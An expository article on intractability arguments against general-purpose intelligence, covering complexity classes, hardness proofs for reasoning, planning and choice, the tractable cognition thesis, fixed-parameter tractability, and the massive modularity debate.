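# Can computational complexity rule out general-purpose intelligence? Intractability arguments and the reply from working systems

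## What an intractability argument claims

Computational complexity theory studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with the problem's size. Some philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have used it to argue that a general-purpose mind is impossible, or that nobody can build one, because the computations would take astronomically long. Their opponents usually reply by pointing to something that already works, such as a human brain, the evolution that produced it, or a trained AI model. Both sides rely heavily on terms such as "intractable", "NP-hard" and "general", and using them loosely can lead either side to claim far more than its argument supports.

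### Problems, instances and growth

In complexity theory, a problem is a family of questions, and an instance is one of those questions. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. The general problem, called Clique, is to find k people who all know each other in a given network, for any network and any number k. Facebook's current network with k = 300 is one instance.

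Hardness is a property of a family of instances, and it describes how the work of solving them grows with n, the size of the input. A single instance has no meaningful complexity, because someone could work out the answer once and write a program that just prints it. For Clique, the obvious method is to try every group, and even a network of 1,000 people contains about 5 × 10²⁶³ groups of 300. Fortnow reports that nobody knows a method much faster than trying them all.

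The main dividing line runs between polynomial running times, which grow no faster than a fixed power of n (n², say, or n³), and running times that outgrow every such power, as 2ⁿ does. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time and intractable if none does. At a billion steps a second, the difference looks like this:

| Steps required | n = 10 | n = 50 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
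| n² | 0.1 microseconds | 2.5 microseconds | 10 microseconds |
| n³ | 1 microsecond | 0.125 milliseconds | 1 millisecond |
| 2ⁿ | 1 microsecond | 13 days | 40 trillion years |
| n! (every ordering of n things) | 3.6 milliseconds | 10⁴⁸ years | 3 × 10¹⁴¹ years |

At n = 10 the cubic method and the exponential one take about the same time, so a test on small inputs would not reveal the difference. At n = 100 the exponential method runs for nearly three thousand times the present age of the universe. A computer a thousand times faster would hardly help the exponential method, which could then handle inputs only about ten items longer, while the cubic method could handle inputs ten times as long. "Polynomial" is only a rough stand-in for "practical", since a method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps is polynomial but far too slow to use.

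### Hardness by reduction

Clique is hard to solve, but a proposed solution is easy to check. For a group of 300 names, a program only has to look up 44,850 pairs. Jigsaws and Sudoku are similar, and MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) uses them to introduce the class NP. NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and the class P contains those it can solve in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP, but no one knows whether every problem in NP is also in P.

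Theorists compare the difficulty of problems using reductions, which are ways of solving one problem with a method for another. Suppose somebody wants to find 300 people in a network, no two of whom are friends. They can make a new network in which strangers are linked and friends are not, then run a Clique method on it. Any fully linked group in the new network consists of mutual strangers in the old one. Making the new network is quick, so a fast method for Clique would give a fast method for finding mutual strangers. Clique is therefore at least as hard as finding mutual strangers. To show that X is hard, one reduces a problem already known to be hard to X, not the other way round.

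A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it in polynomial time. Clique is NP-hard, and so are colouring a map with three colours so that no neighbours match and finding the shortest tour of a list of cities (the travelling salesman problem). Fortnow counts tens of thousands of NP problems that all reduce to one another, so either all of them have fast methods or none does. Computational Complexity's *Demaine-Gasarch-Hajiaghayi have written a book that is a sequel* (2026), which presents a new textbook on the subject, includes an example from a board game, deciding whether the next player in Settlers of Catan can win immediately. A claim that a mental task is intractable usually rests on a formal model of the task and a reduction from an NP-hard problem to that model.

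NP-hardness is worst-case hardness. If a problem is NP-hard and P ≠ NP, no method is fast on every instance. But most instances may still be easy, including all those that arise in practice. Fortnow writes on the blog Computational Complexity that P ≠ NP could coexist with solvers and neural networks that work perfectly well on the problems people care about.

An NP-hard problem does not necessarily take 2ⁿ steps, though many people have treated the two as the same. In 3-SAT, the standard example, the task is to set each of n variables to true or false so that every condition in a list is met, where each condition can be met in three ways. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, proposed in 1999, was that every method for 3-SAT needs time 2ᶜⁿ for some fixed c above zero. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026. Computational Complexity reported that the exponent in the new algorithm's running time is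 of the order of n·log log n/√(log n), which grows more slowly than n. The running time still outgrows every polynomial, so 3-SAT is still not known to be in P. The result does not speed up the travelling salesman problem, for which the best methods still take roughly 2ⁿ steps.

The refutation also shows that a result about growth can be irrelevant at the input sizes any computer handles. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates the input size at which such methods become worthwhile. For one class of them, that size on general 3-SAT is at least about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, while the observable universe has about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. Hardness theorems have the same limitation, because a proof that a problem is NP-hard concerns what happens as the input size grows without bound. By itself, it doesn't determine how hard the problem is at the sizes a brain deals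 with.

### Why the results are conditional

Nobody has proved that P ≠ NP, and on 3 December 2026 Fortnow described the question as the biggest open problem in mathematics. Most claims that a problem is intractable therefore take the form "if P ≠ NP, then no polynomial-time method exists." If P = NP, Clique and the tens of thousands of problems equivalent to it would all be tractable.

Smaller surprises of this sort have happened before. Mathematicians had known since the mid-1970s that testing whether a number is prime belongs to NP, but three computer scientists in Kanpur proved that it belongs to P only in 2002, as MIT Technology Review recounts. Several more surprises came in the autumn of 2026. Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Fortnow, listed four favourite hardness assumptions and counted three of them, including the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as refuted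 within about a month.

That record may cast some doubt on P ≠ NP too, but the case for P ≠ NP was always stronger. Gasarch had two reasons for believing it. Many people have looked for fast methods for NP-complete problems (the NP-hard problems that are themselves in NP) and failed, and a fast method for one of them would give fast methods for everything in NP. Long failure was also a reason to trust the three assumptions that fell, and it proved to be weak evidence. But no theorem tied all of NP to any of those three, a lack that Gasarch had regretted two years before.

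Proofs of hardness have also come quickly. In November 2026 Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, the counterpart of P ≠ NP for computations that use only addition and multiplication. Fortnow's *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that this does not settle the original question, because such computations may be much weaker than general ones and the proof offers no technique for handling the full power of a computer. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, two researchers found in an OpenAI paper the first better-than-linear lower bound for general logic circuits on a problem of this kind, checking a list for duplicates. The bound is n(log n)ᵃ gates for some positive a. Proving P ≠ NP by this route would require a much larger bound, one beyond every polynomial, for a problem in NP.

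Experts read these events differently. Fortnow expects no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote after the same run of results that he now feels a proof "is not far". Both expect P ≠ NP to be true, and which of them is right about the date doesn't matter much for a debate about minds. If P ≠ NP were proved, the intractability results would no longer depend on assuming it, but they would still describe only the worst case. Even a proof that P = NP might change nothing in practice, since, as Fortnow points out, the algorithm could be too slow for anyone to use.

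### Uncomputable, intractable, unlearnable

People who say that a machine "can't" do something may mean any of three things. A task is uncomputable if no program performs it, however long the program runs. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that such tasks exist, and the usual example is predicting, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. A task is intractable if programs for it exist but every one of them takes too long on some inputs. Stephen Cook and Richard Karp began the systematic study of intractability in 1971 and 1972. A task is unlearnable, in the sense Leslie Valiant made precise in 1984, if a fast program for it may well exist but no learner can find it from a feasible amount of data.

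These limits differ in what would overcome them. Unlimited time would make an intractable task solvable, but not an uncomputable one. If a task is merely unlearnable, having the finished program would be enough. That wouldn't help with an intractable task, because the program would still be too slow.

Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts the best-known arguments against language models (AI systems that produce text one piece at a time) by whether they imply that human-level language is uncomputable, intractable, or impossible for models to learn from feasible data. The remaining arguments fall into two further classes. In one, critics hold that the models lack the capacity to represent what they would need, as when they liken them to simple tables of word frequencies. In the other, critics hold that language is not a computational process, so asking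 a computer for it is a category error. Guerzhoy also separates assertions that a limit exists, which require proof, from suggestions that one may exist, which are conjectures.

Arguments from Gödel's incompleteness theorems concern uncomputability, not intractability. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The physicist Roger Penrose argues from this that human understanding goes beyond anything a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can do. If Penrose is right, no increase in speed would let a machine match human understanding, and neither would a proof that P = NP. Intractability arguments accept that a program for thinking exists but object that it would take too long to run. The philosopher Jerry Fodor makes this kind of objection when he raises the frame problem, roughly the problem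 of working out which of one's beliefs a new situation affects. Guerzhoy classes Fodor's argument among the conjectures, because Fodor does not claim that people always solve the problem exactly.

On Guerzhoy's analysis, a surprising number of arguments are about learning. One example is the complaint that language models have no internal model of the world. Mathematical results suggest that large enough networks can represent a very wide range of mechanisms, so the question is whether training on text would ever produce such a model, rather than whether a network could represent one.

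Intractability and unlearnability overlap because learning is itself a computation. It can fail because there is too little data or because processing the data takes too long. Guerzhoy classifies the most ambitious recent argument, made in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024), under learnability, but its central theorem is an intractability theorem about a learning problem.

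### What counts as general

General-purpose intelligence here means the ability to handle new problems across many unrelated domains, drawing on any relevant knowledge. Van Rooij and colleagues illustrate it with a person who plays chess, wonders why the opponent has stormed out of the room, and later puts the episode into a novel. A chess program works within a fixed board and fixed rules, but any of the person's beliefs might turn out to matter to any problem. Complexity arguments focus on general-purpose intelligence because it is open-ended in this way.

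A human-level system does as well as people do across the tasks that people can manage, while a human-like system behaves as people behave, including making their mistakes. Yampolskiy (2021), in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, imagines a customer who tries out a human-level AI and finds that it can neither multiply 317 by 913 nor remember a phone number. The makers reply that most people can't either. They have built in human failings that a system could lack and still be human-level. A machine could match people at everything useful and be nothing like them, so a proof that human-like behaviour is out of reach would not automatically apply to human-level ability.

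People also dispute whether human intelligence is general at all. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who long led AI research at Meta, has denied it for years. In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called human intelligence "actually quite specialized" and the phrase "artificial general intelligence" a misnomer. In his best illustration, which Yampolskiy quotes, a surgeon cuts an infant's optic nerve, which has about a million fibres, and inserts a device that shuffles the fibres in a fixed random order. All the information still reaches the brain, but LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people do, because the visual cortex comes wired for inputs in which neighbouring fibres carry neighbouring points. A learner without this built-in assumption would find the shuffled signal no harder to learn from than the original.

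In December 2025 the disagreement became a public quarrel. LeCun called the idea of general intelligence "complete BS", and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*. Particle.news' *Musk Backs Hassabis in Public Clash With LeCun Over 'General Intelligence'* summarises their arguments. Hassabis held that brains and today's large AI models approximate Turing machines, so they could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He accepted that any practical system has to specialise to some extent because of the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that all methods perform equally well when averaged over every conceivable problem. LeCun objected to calling human intelligence "general" and pointed to how inefficient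 people are at tasks such as chess.

Hassabis and LeCun were partly answering different questions. Hassabis's point is about computability, since he assumes "enough time, memory and data". LeCun's complaint about efficiency concerns what a mind can do or learn with the resources it really has. Both can be right, because a brain might in principle be able to carry out any computation, given enough time and paper, and still be good at only a small fraction of possible tasks.

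What an intractability argument shows depends heavily on which sense of "general" it uses. The definition above requires competence across many unrelated domains rather than all conceivable ones, and humans meet it. Yampolskiy reserves "general" for an agent that can learn anything any other agent can learn, a standard humans do not meet. An argument that such universal intelligence is infeasible might well succeed, but it would not rule out the kind of mind that people have and that AI companies say they are trying to build.

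### The argument and its two targets

Most intractability arguments share a skeleton:

1. General-purpose intelligence requires solving problem X.
2. X is intractable.
3. No physical system solves intractable problems.
4. So no physical system has general-purpose intelligence.

The conclusion follows only if "solve" has the same meaning throughout the argument. Complexity theory supports line 2 if solving X means getting every instance right, at every size. Line 3 is then plausible too, though it assumes that physics offers no shortcut around the limits of computers. Few theorists expect even quantum computers to provide one, and Aaronson warns at the top of his blog that they won't solve hard problems instantly by trying every answer in parallel. In a looser sense of "solve", line 3 is false, because delivery firms routinely plan decent routes and route planning includes the travelling salesman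 problem.

So line 1 must also use the strict sense, in which a general-purpose mind must get X right on every instance, however large. That is a strong claim about minds, and no theorem about X can support it. The support has to come from psychology or philosophy, and it is usually the weakest part of the argument.

Few people who argue this way accept line 4 as it stands, because they consider human beings counterexamples. Some instead reject whatever theory of thinking led to line 1. Others conclude that the human mind is less general than it seems. Still others shift the argument from how a mind thinks to how anyone could come to have one.

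That last step changes which computation the argument is about. Running a finished mind, so that it thinks and acts, can take far less computation than finding one through learning, evolution or engineering. Similarly, anyone who knows the setting can open a lock with 100 on-off switches within minutes, but a burglar trying a billion settings a second might need the 40 trillion years in the table above.

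Van Rooij and colleagues' argument depends on the difference between finding a program and running it. They grant that the finished program runs in polynomial time, and even that all human thinking is tractable. In their Ingenia Theorem, they claim that finding a human-like program from samples of human behaviour is intractable. Pointing out how fast a brain or a chatbot replies doesn't rebut this claim, because it concerns only how long the program takes to run. Conversely, a mind that was easy to find could still be too slow to use.

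The existence-proof reply applies both to running a general-purpose mind and to finding one. Human brains handle new problems across unrelated domains within seconds or days, so running such a mind cannot require solving an intractable problem. Evolution and childhood learning produced those brains with the resources of one planet, so finding such a mind cannot require solving one either. The strength of the reply depends on whether the working system really does what was declared impossible.

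## Why unrestricted reasoning is intractable, and what follows for theories of mind

An intractability argument needs a problem that a general-purpose mind would have to solve, and a proof that the problem is hard. Keeping beliefs consistent, working out probabilities, planning and choosing the best action all look like things a general-purpose mind does. Theorists have proved that each is intractable when nothing limits the inputs, assuming, as usual, that P ≠ NP.

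### Four hard problems

Consistency is the simplest. The input is a set of beliefs, each built from true-or-false propositions with "and", "or" and "not", and the question is whether all the beliefs could be true together. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak illustrated the difficulty in his 1986 book *Minimal Rationality*. His 1988 paper *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science* sets out the arithmetic for 138 logically independent propositions. A truth table lists every way of making them true or false, so it has 2¹³⁸ lines, or about 3.5 × 10⁴¹. Cherniak imagines a computer that checks one line in the time light takes to cross a proton, which comes to 2.9 × 10²³ lines a second. In 20 billion years, his figure for the age of the universe, or about 6.3 × 10¹⁷ seconds, the computer would check about 1.8 × 10⁴¹ lines, just over half the table.

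Using the current estimate of 13.8 billion years for the age of the universe reduces the largest truth table the computer could finish only from 137 propositions to 136, because each extra proposition doubles the work. Cherniak roughly estimated a person's total stock of words, concepts, facts, goals and memories at 2.3 million items.

The example shows that truth tables are slow, but it doesn't rule out a fast method. In 1971, Stephen Cook proved that this kind of consistency problem is NP-hard, so if P ≠ NP, every method is slow on some sets of beliefs.

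Reasoning with degrees of belief is no easier. A Bayesian network represents uncertain knowledge as a set of variables (flu, fever, a positive test) with arrows from causes to effects. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of its direct causes. The task is to compute the exact probability of one variable given some observations. The obvious method adds up the probabilities of all possible combinations of values, and 30 yes-or-no variables have about a billion combinations.

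In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, by reduction from 3-SAT, the problem of setting n true-or-false variables to meet every condition in a list. Each 3-SAT variable becomes a fair coin in the network. Each condition becomes a node that is true if the coins satisfy it, and a chain of nodes checks whether all the conditions are true. The last node in the chain has a probability above zero of being true exactly when some setting meets every condition. A fast method for exact inference would therefore solve any 3-SAT problem quickly. It would also count the settings that work, since their number is that probability multiplied by 2ⁿ.

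Planning is probably harder still. In the standard formal version, the input is the facts that hold at the start, a goal, and a set of actions, each with preconditions and effects. The planner has to decide whether any sequence of actions leads from the start to the goal. With n true-or-false facts there are 2ⁿ states, and even the shortest plan may be extremely long. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves with 20 discs and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ with 64. A plan may therefore be too long to write down, so it can't always be checked quickly the way a solution to an NP problem can.

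Tom Bylander showed in 1994 that this planning problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. This is true even if no action has more than two preconditions and two effects. PSPACE contains every problem in NP and, most theorists believe, many others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives a more familiar PSPACE-complete problem, deciding whether Black can force a win from a given position in a version of Go with slightly modified rules and a board of any size.

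The last of the four problems is rational choice. On the classical definition, a rational agent maximises expected utility, which means it picks the action whose possible outcomes have the highest average value, weighted by probability. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, state this as a computational problem. The input is a mental representation of a situation and a set of candidate actions, and the output is an action with the highest expected utility relative to that representation. They report, citing work by Bossaerts and colleagues, that no polynomial-time process does this for every situation.

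The word "situation" covers more than choosing from a short menu with known odds, which takes only a little multiplication. The odds may have to be computed from a Bayesian network, and the actions may be combinations of smaller choices. In her doctoral dissertation, *Tractable Cognition*, van Rooij (2003) proved that choosing the best subset of a set of options is NP-hard even when the options are equally good and the only complication is that some pairs clash. Fifty options have about 10¹⁵ subsets.

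### The tractable cognition thesis

People nevertheless plan holidays, diagnose illnesses and decide what to have for dinner in a practical amount of time. Cognitive scientists have mostly concluded that theories on which the mind solves these problems in full are flawed. Such theories describe a mental ability as a function, a rule that pairs every possible input (such as a scene or a set of beliefs) with an output. According to the tractable cognition thesis, minds compute only tractable functions, so a theory that attributes an intractable one to them is false as it stands. Marcello Frixione argued for the thesis in 2001, taking "tractable" to mean computable in polynomial time, and van Rooij named it. Van Rooij (2018) quotes a version from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues, who require a model's computations to be feasible in the world people live in as well as in experiments,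 and add that this "eliminates NP-hard models that lead to computational explosion".

The reasoning runs as follows:

1. People do a certain thing, such as understanding speech, quickly and across a great variety of cases.
2. A theory holds that doing it consists in computing function f.
3. f is intractable.
4. No physical system computes intractable functions.
5. So the theory is wrong about what people compute.

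The argument that general-purpose minds are impossible also uses lines 3 and 4, in effect. The conclusion here is different because line 1 takes the human mind as a working example. A philosopher who starts from a definition of intelligence and deduces that nothing can satisfy it still has to account for people, whereas a psychologist who starts from people will change the definition instead. Anyone who uses the thesis this way has therefore already accepted the human mind as an existence proof.

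Van Rooij responds to what she calls the Super-Human Argument. Some researchers observe that people effortlessly do things that current models describe as intractable, and infer that tractability doesn't limit human minds. She replies that anyone who thinks the mind computes should conclude instead that either the models or the criterion of tractability is wrong. She never considers the possibility that people might not really be doing these things.

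However, people don't keep their beliefs consistent. *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory* (Cherniak, 1983) gives the example of penicillin. For at least a decade before Alexander Fleming discovered it, many microbiologists knew that moulds cause clear spots in bacterial cultures, and that a clear spot means no bacteria are growing. Yet they did not consider that moulds might release something that stops bacteria. Cherniak suggests that they had filed one belief under laboratory contamination and the other under theory. People can hold only about six items in working memory, and they notice a connection or a contradiction only when both beliefs are there together. So the existence of human minds shows that some tractable process produces what people actually do, mistakes included, but not that perfect consistency is tractable.

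Van Rooij compares several ways psychologists have reacted to hardness results. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater wanted to abandon logic-based theories of everyday reasoning because checking consistency is NP-hard. Hector Levesque saw the same difficulty but proposed adjusting the logic. John Tsotsos similarly revised his model of vision after finding that visual search is NP-complete if it works from the image alone, adding the assumption that higher-level knowledge narrows the search. Paul Thagard and Karsten Verbeurgt kept an intractable theory of reasoning unchanged and supposed that the mind approximates it.

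Van Rooij thinks only adjusting the theory makes sense, since one hardness result can't refute a whole framework. Abandoning the framework may not make the problem tractable anyway. Oaksford and Chater moved from logic to Bayesian inference, which they admitted has intractability problems just as bad.

### Polynomial time or a small parameter

How far a theory has to change depends on what counts as tractable. Frixione's polynomial-time version, the P-Cognition thesis, rules out every NP-hard function if P ≠ NP. Van Rooij (2008) argues that it may be too strict, and that scientists who rely on it risk rejecting true theories. She proposes the FPT-Cognition thesis instead, which uses fixed-parameter tractability, a notion from the computer scientists Rod Downey and Michael Fellows. Sometimes only one feature of the input makes the number of steps explode. If k measures that feature, the problem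 is fixed-parameter tractable for k when some method solves it in about f(k) · nᵃ steps, where n is the size of the input, a is a constant, and f can be any function of k, however fast it grows. The input can then be large, provided k stays small.

The textbook example is Vertex Cover, an NP-hard problem. Suppose a detective has n witness statements, some of which contradict each other, and wants to know whether discarding at most k statements would remove every contradiction. The detective could try every group of k statements, but a better way is to start with any contradictory pair. At least one of the two statements has to go, so the detective tries discarding each in turn, and in each case moves on to a contradiction that remains. Each line of attempts stops after k discards, so there are at most about 2ᵏ lines to follow, and the total work is of the order of 2ᵏ · n.

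The table uses van Rooij's illustrative speed of 10,000 steps a second and generously counts each group tried as a single step:

| Statements to discard | Branching, n = 100 | Every group, n = 100 | Branching, n = 1,000 | Every group, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 10 | 10 seconds | 55 years | 1.7 minutes | 830 billion years |
| k = 20 | 2.9 hours | 1.7 billion years | 29 hours | 10³⁰ years |
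| k = 50 | 360,000 years | 3 × 10¹⁷ years | 3.6 million years | 3 × 10⁷³ years |

Ten times as many statements make the branching method only ten times slower, but ten more discards make it about a thousand times slower. It is also useless for 50 discards (k = 50). How small k must be depends on the efficiency of the method as well. Van Rooij cites an algorithm from 2001 that takes on the order of 1.28ᵏ + kn steps. Taken at face value, that formula gives about 23 seconds for discarding 50 statements out of 100, and about nine billion years for discarding 200 out of 1,000.

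Many hard problems do not become tractable this way, or at least not with the obvious parameter. In Dominating Set, the task is to find k people in a network such that everyone else knows at least one of them. It looks much like Vertex Cover, and trying every group of k is equally slow for both. But Dominating Set is W[1]-hard for k. W[1]-hardness is this theory's counterpart of NP-hardness, so theorists believe that no method solves Dominating Set in f(k) · nᵃ steps.

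When a theory is intractable, it is therefore useful for psychologists to ask which feature makes it so and whether that feature is small in real life. In Thagard's theory of coherence, which he has applied to jurors reaching a verdict, a person has to accept some propositions and reject others so as to satisfy as many constraints as possible, giving more weight to the important ones. Positive constraints link propositions that support each other, and negative constraints link propositions that conflict. Van Rooij proved that this problem is NP-hard but fixed-parameter tractable for the number of negative constraints, m. Her method takes on the order of 2ᵐ · n³ steps for n propositions. Jurors could thus find the most coherent verdict even with a great many propositions, provided that few of them conflict. Researchers could count the conflicts in real trials to see whether this condition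 holds.

The weakness of this version is the word "small", which van Rooij leaves to be settled by observation. Without that word the thesis would be empty, because every problem in NP is fixed-parameter tractable if k is the size of the whole input. She grants the objection that some mental tasks have inputs too small for intractability to matter, but her thesis already classes those tasks as tractable. The debate is about tasks with large inputs.

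Supporters of the polynomial-time version have raised two kinds of objection to the new thesis. Some say it adds nothing, because holding k fixed just gives a special case that can be solved in polynomial time. Van Rooij replies that k remains a variable, and the table shows the difference. Trying every group of k also takes polynomial time for any fixed k, but the power of n grows with k, whereas in the branching method it stays the same. Others find even polynomial time too generous. Laura Martignon and Michael Schmitt considered anything slower than n² too slow for a mind. But a method that takes 2ᵏ + n steps isn't polynomial, and with k = 10 it takes fewer than n² steps on every input of 33 items or more.

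There is some evidence that the fixed-parameter version of the thesis fits people better than the polynomial-time version. *Tractability and the computational mind*, a survey chapter covering categorisation, the processing of meaning and social reasoning, reports several cases in which the fixed-parameter version succeeds and the polynomial-time version fails. It also describes a case in social reasoning where the tasks people find difficult are not the ones that complexity theory ranks as harder. This doesn't refute the thesis, which concerns what minds can compute at all and not which feasible tasks will feel hard, but it does mean that complexity classes shouldn't be used to measure mental effort.

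### Ways round the constraint

Brains do many things at once, while theorists usually state hardness results for machines that take one step at a time. Van Rooij answers that S processors can at best divide the running time by S, which makes little difference when that time grows exponentially. Cherniak put the number of neurons in the human cortex at ten billion. If each could check truth-table lines as fast as his imaginary computer, the limit would rise only from 137 propositions to 170. A machine whose number of processors grew exponentially with the input would avoid the time limit, but it would soon run out of space for them.

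Another objection is that brains are non-deterministic, and that non-deterministic machines solve NP problems in polynomial time. This confuses two meanings of "non-deterministic". Theorists count a non-deterministic Turing machine as solving a problem if any one of its possible runs reaches the answer, as though it always guessed right. A brain that makes random choices has no guarantee of guessing right. If only one line of the 138-proposition table makes all the beliefs true, a random guess finds it with a probability of about 3 in 10⁴². Cleverer uses of randomness might do better, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists whether they could make NP problems tractable as an open question.

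A more popular response is that the mind uses heuristics, rules of thumb that usually give decent answers. Van Rooij points out that a heuristic doesn't compute the function it replaces. If people use heuristic M, the right theory is that they compute whatever M computes, not the intractable function. If an answer within a guaranteed margin of error is good enough, that should be part of the theory, and the difficulty of the revised problem has to be worked out again. Her reply is convincing, but it also weakens the case against general-purpose minds. If people get by on M, they are a general-purpose system that doesn't solve the intractable problem, so the claim that such a system must solve it is false.

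Van Rooij is less persuasive on average cases. Some critics say that a task that is intractable in the worst case may be manageable on typical inputs. She answers that worst cases do occur in practice, and that if they never did, the mind would be solving a restricted problem with a worst case of its own. She also thinks worst-case and average-case difficulty often agree. In her example, finding one particular subset of n things takes 2ⁿ tries at worst and half as many on average, which is still exponential. But this assumes a search through the subsets in no helpful order. She concedes that the two measures can diverge when some inputs are much more likely than others, and in everyday life some inputs surely are.

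The most radical critics deny that thinking is computation. Some mean only that the mind doesn't manipulate symbols the way early AI programs did. Van Rooij replies that complexity theory doesn't require symbols and applies equally to neural networks. Others say that some mental processes run indefinitely without producing an output, and she accepts that her analysis leaves those out. Still others think the brain produces its outputs by non-computational means, but she objects that an unspecified mechanism explains nothing. She thinks even people who reject computation altogether could use the thesis against their rivals, because if every computational theory of human thought kept turning out to be intractable, that would be evidence that thought isn't computation. So far that hasn't happened, since researchers have found tractable versions of theories such as Thagard's.

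Finally, many psychologists would rather let experiments decide between theories. Van Rooij agrees that every theory must eventually be tested against data, and claims only that tractability can rule out some theories beforehand. She could have made a stronger claim, because laboratory tasks are usually small. With ten items, a cubic process and an exponential one take about equally long, so two theories that differ in this way could fit every ten-item experiment equally well, even though only the cubic one could be true of a person considering a hundred items.

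## The argument that a feasible mind must be made of specialised parts

Exact reasoning over unrestricted inputs takes too long, so a theory of the mind has to allow inexact reasoning or restrict the inputs. Many evolutionary psychologists, who explain mental abilities as products of natural selection, restrict the inputs. They hold that the mind has little or no general reasoning mechanism and consists wholly or mostly of modules, specialised mechanisms that each deal with one kind of problem. This view is called massive modularity, and one of the main arguments for it is that no other kind of mind could think fast enough to survive.

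The debate began with Fodor's 1983 book *The Modularity of Mind*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists nine features by which Fodor recognised a module, including speed, automatic operation and a narrow subject matter. He treated another, informational encapsulation, as more or less essential. An encapsulated mechanism can use only its current input and its own store of information, whatever else the person knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal even after the viewer has measured them, because the viewer's knowledge doesn't reach whatever part of the visual system judges length. Fodor thought that perception and language were modular and that reasoning was not. Massive modularity is the view that reasoning is modular too.

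### From combinatorial explosion to modules

Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, published a well-known version of the argument in 1994, which Samuels (1998), in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis*, reconstructs and criticises. They begin with a test. Our ancestors survived and reproduced in the Pleistocene, so any proposed design for the human mind must be able, at least in principle, to solve the problems they had to solve. Cosmides and Tooby think that a mind with nothing but general mechanisms would fail this test, and one of their reasons is computational:

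1. A general mechanism has no built-in content, neither knowledge of particular subjects nor procedures for dealing with them.
2. Without such content, it has to evaluate every alternative it can define.
3. The number of alternatives grows exponentially with the complexity of the problem.
4. So a general mechanism can't solve biologically ordinary problems in the time an organism has.
5. Our ancestors did solve them in time.
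6. So the human mind contains specialised mechanisms.

A forager with ten possible actions at each step has a trillion possible twelve-step plans, and a mechanism with no information about foraging would have no basis for skipping any of them.

Their other two reasons concern learning. First, what counts as a mistake differs between areas of life (people should help their kin but not mate with them), so a general learner has no single signal of success. Second, some useful regularities take many generations to show, so nobody could learn them from their own observations. An example is Hamilton's rule, which says that natural selection favours helping a relative when the harm to the helper's reproduction is less than the benefit to the relative's reproduction multiplied by how closely the two are related.

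The philosopher Peter Carruthers gives a shorter argument in *The mind is a system of modules shaped by natural selection*. He argues that the mind is a computational system and that holistic processes, which can draw on anything the person believes, are computationally intractable, so the mind must consist wholly or largely of modules. Carruthers says that almost everyone accepts the premise about intractability, and that anyone who tries to program a mental process soon sees the need to split it into separate problems. But he cites no theorem for the premise. The proofs that consistency checking and planning are hard apply to those particular problems, not to holistic processes in general.

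Carruthers's argument also depends on a distinction between a mechanism's inputs and its database. Sperber's *In Defense of Massive Modularity* illustrates it with a device that recognises words. The inputs are the sounds of speech, and the database is a dictionary the device consults. Encapsulation limits only the database, so a module can accept inputs on any subject. Carruthers imagines a simple module for deciding what to do. It takes the strongest current desire and searches memory for a belief of the form "if Q, then I get what I want". If the animal can do Q on the spot, it does. Otherwise the module looks for a way to bring about Q, and if it finds none within a set number of steps, it turns to the next desire. Any belief might be an input, but the module can do very little with it. Carruthers admits that human decision-making is plainly not like this, since people reason in many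 logical forms and mix subjects freely.

### Fodor's opposite conclusion

Fodor accepts that holistic processes look infeasible, but he thinks ordinary reasoning is obviously holistic, so he concludes that the problem lies with current computational theories. On the theory he traces to Turing, a mental process responds only to the form of the representations it is currently handling. Yet what someone should conclude from a piece of evidence may depend on anything else they believe. "In principle, our botany constrains our astronomy," Fodor wrote (quoted in Carruthers's *Moderately Massive Modularity*). No one knows how to make a computation sensitive to everything a person believes without overloading it. Fodor therefore expected computational psychology to explain perception and language but to make no progress on thought itself for the foreseeable future.

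He ties this to the frame problem, a name that covers two quite different difficulties. The narrower one is a problem in logic that John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example of a program with one rule for what painting does to an object's colour and another for what moving does to its position. Someone paints a red object blue and then moves it into the garden. The program can't deduce that the object is still blue, because it has no rule that moving leaves colour unchanged. Its designers could add a rule for every property that each action leaves unchanged, but with 100 actions and 1,000 properties they would need almost 100,000 rules.

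The designers want a default rule that things stay as they are unless there is reason to think otherwise. Classical logic can't express such a rule, because in classical logic a new premise never cancels an old conclusion. Researchers developed logics in which it can, and according to the encyclopedia, they have more or less solved this version of the problem.

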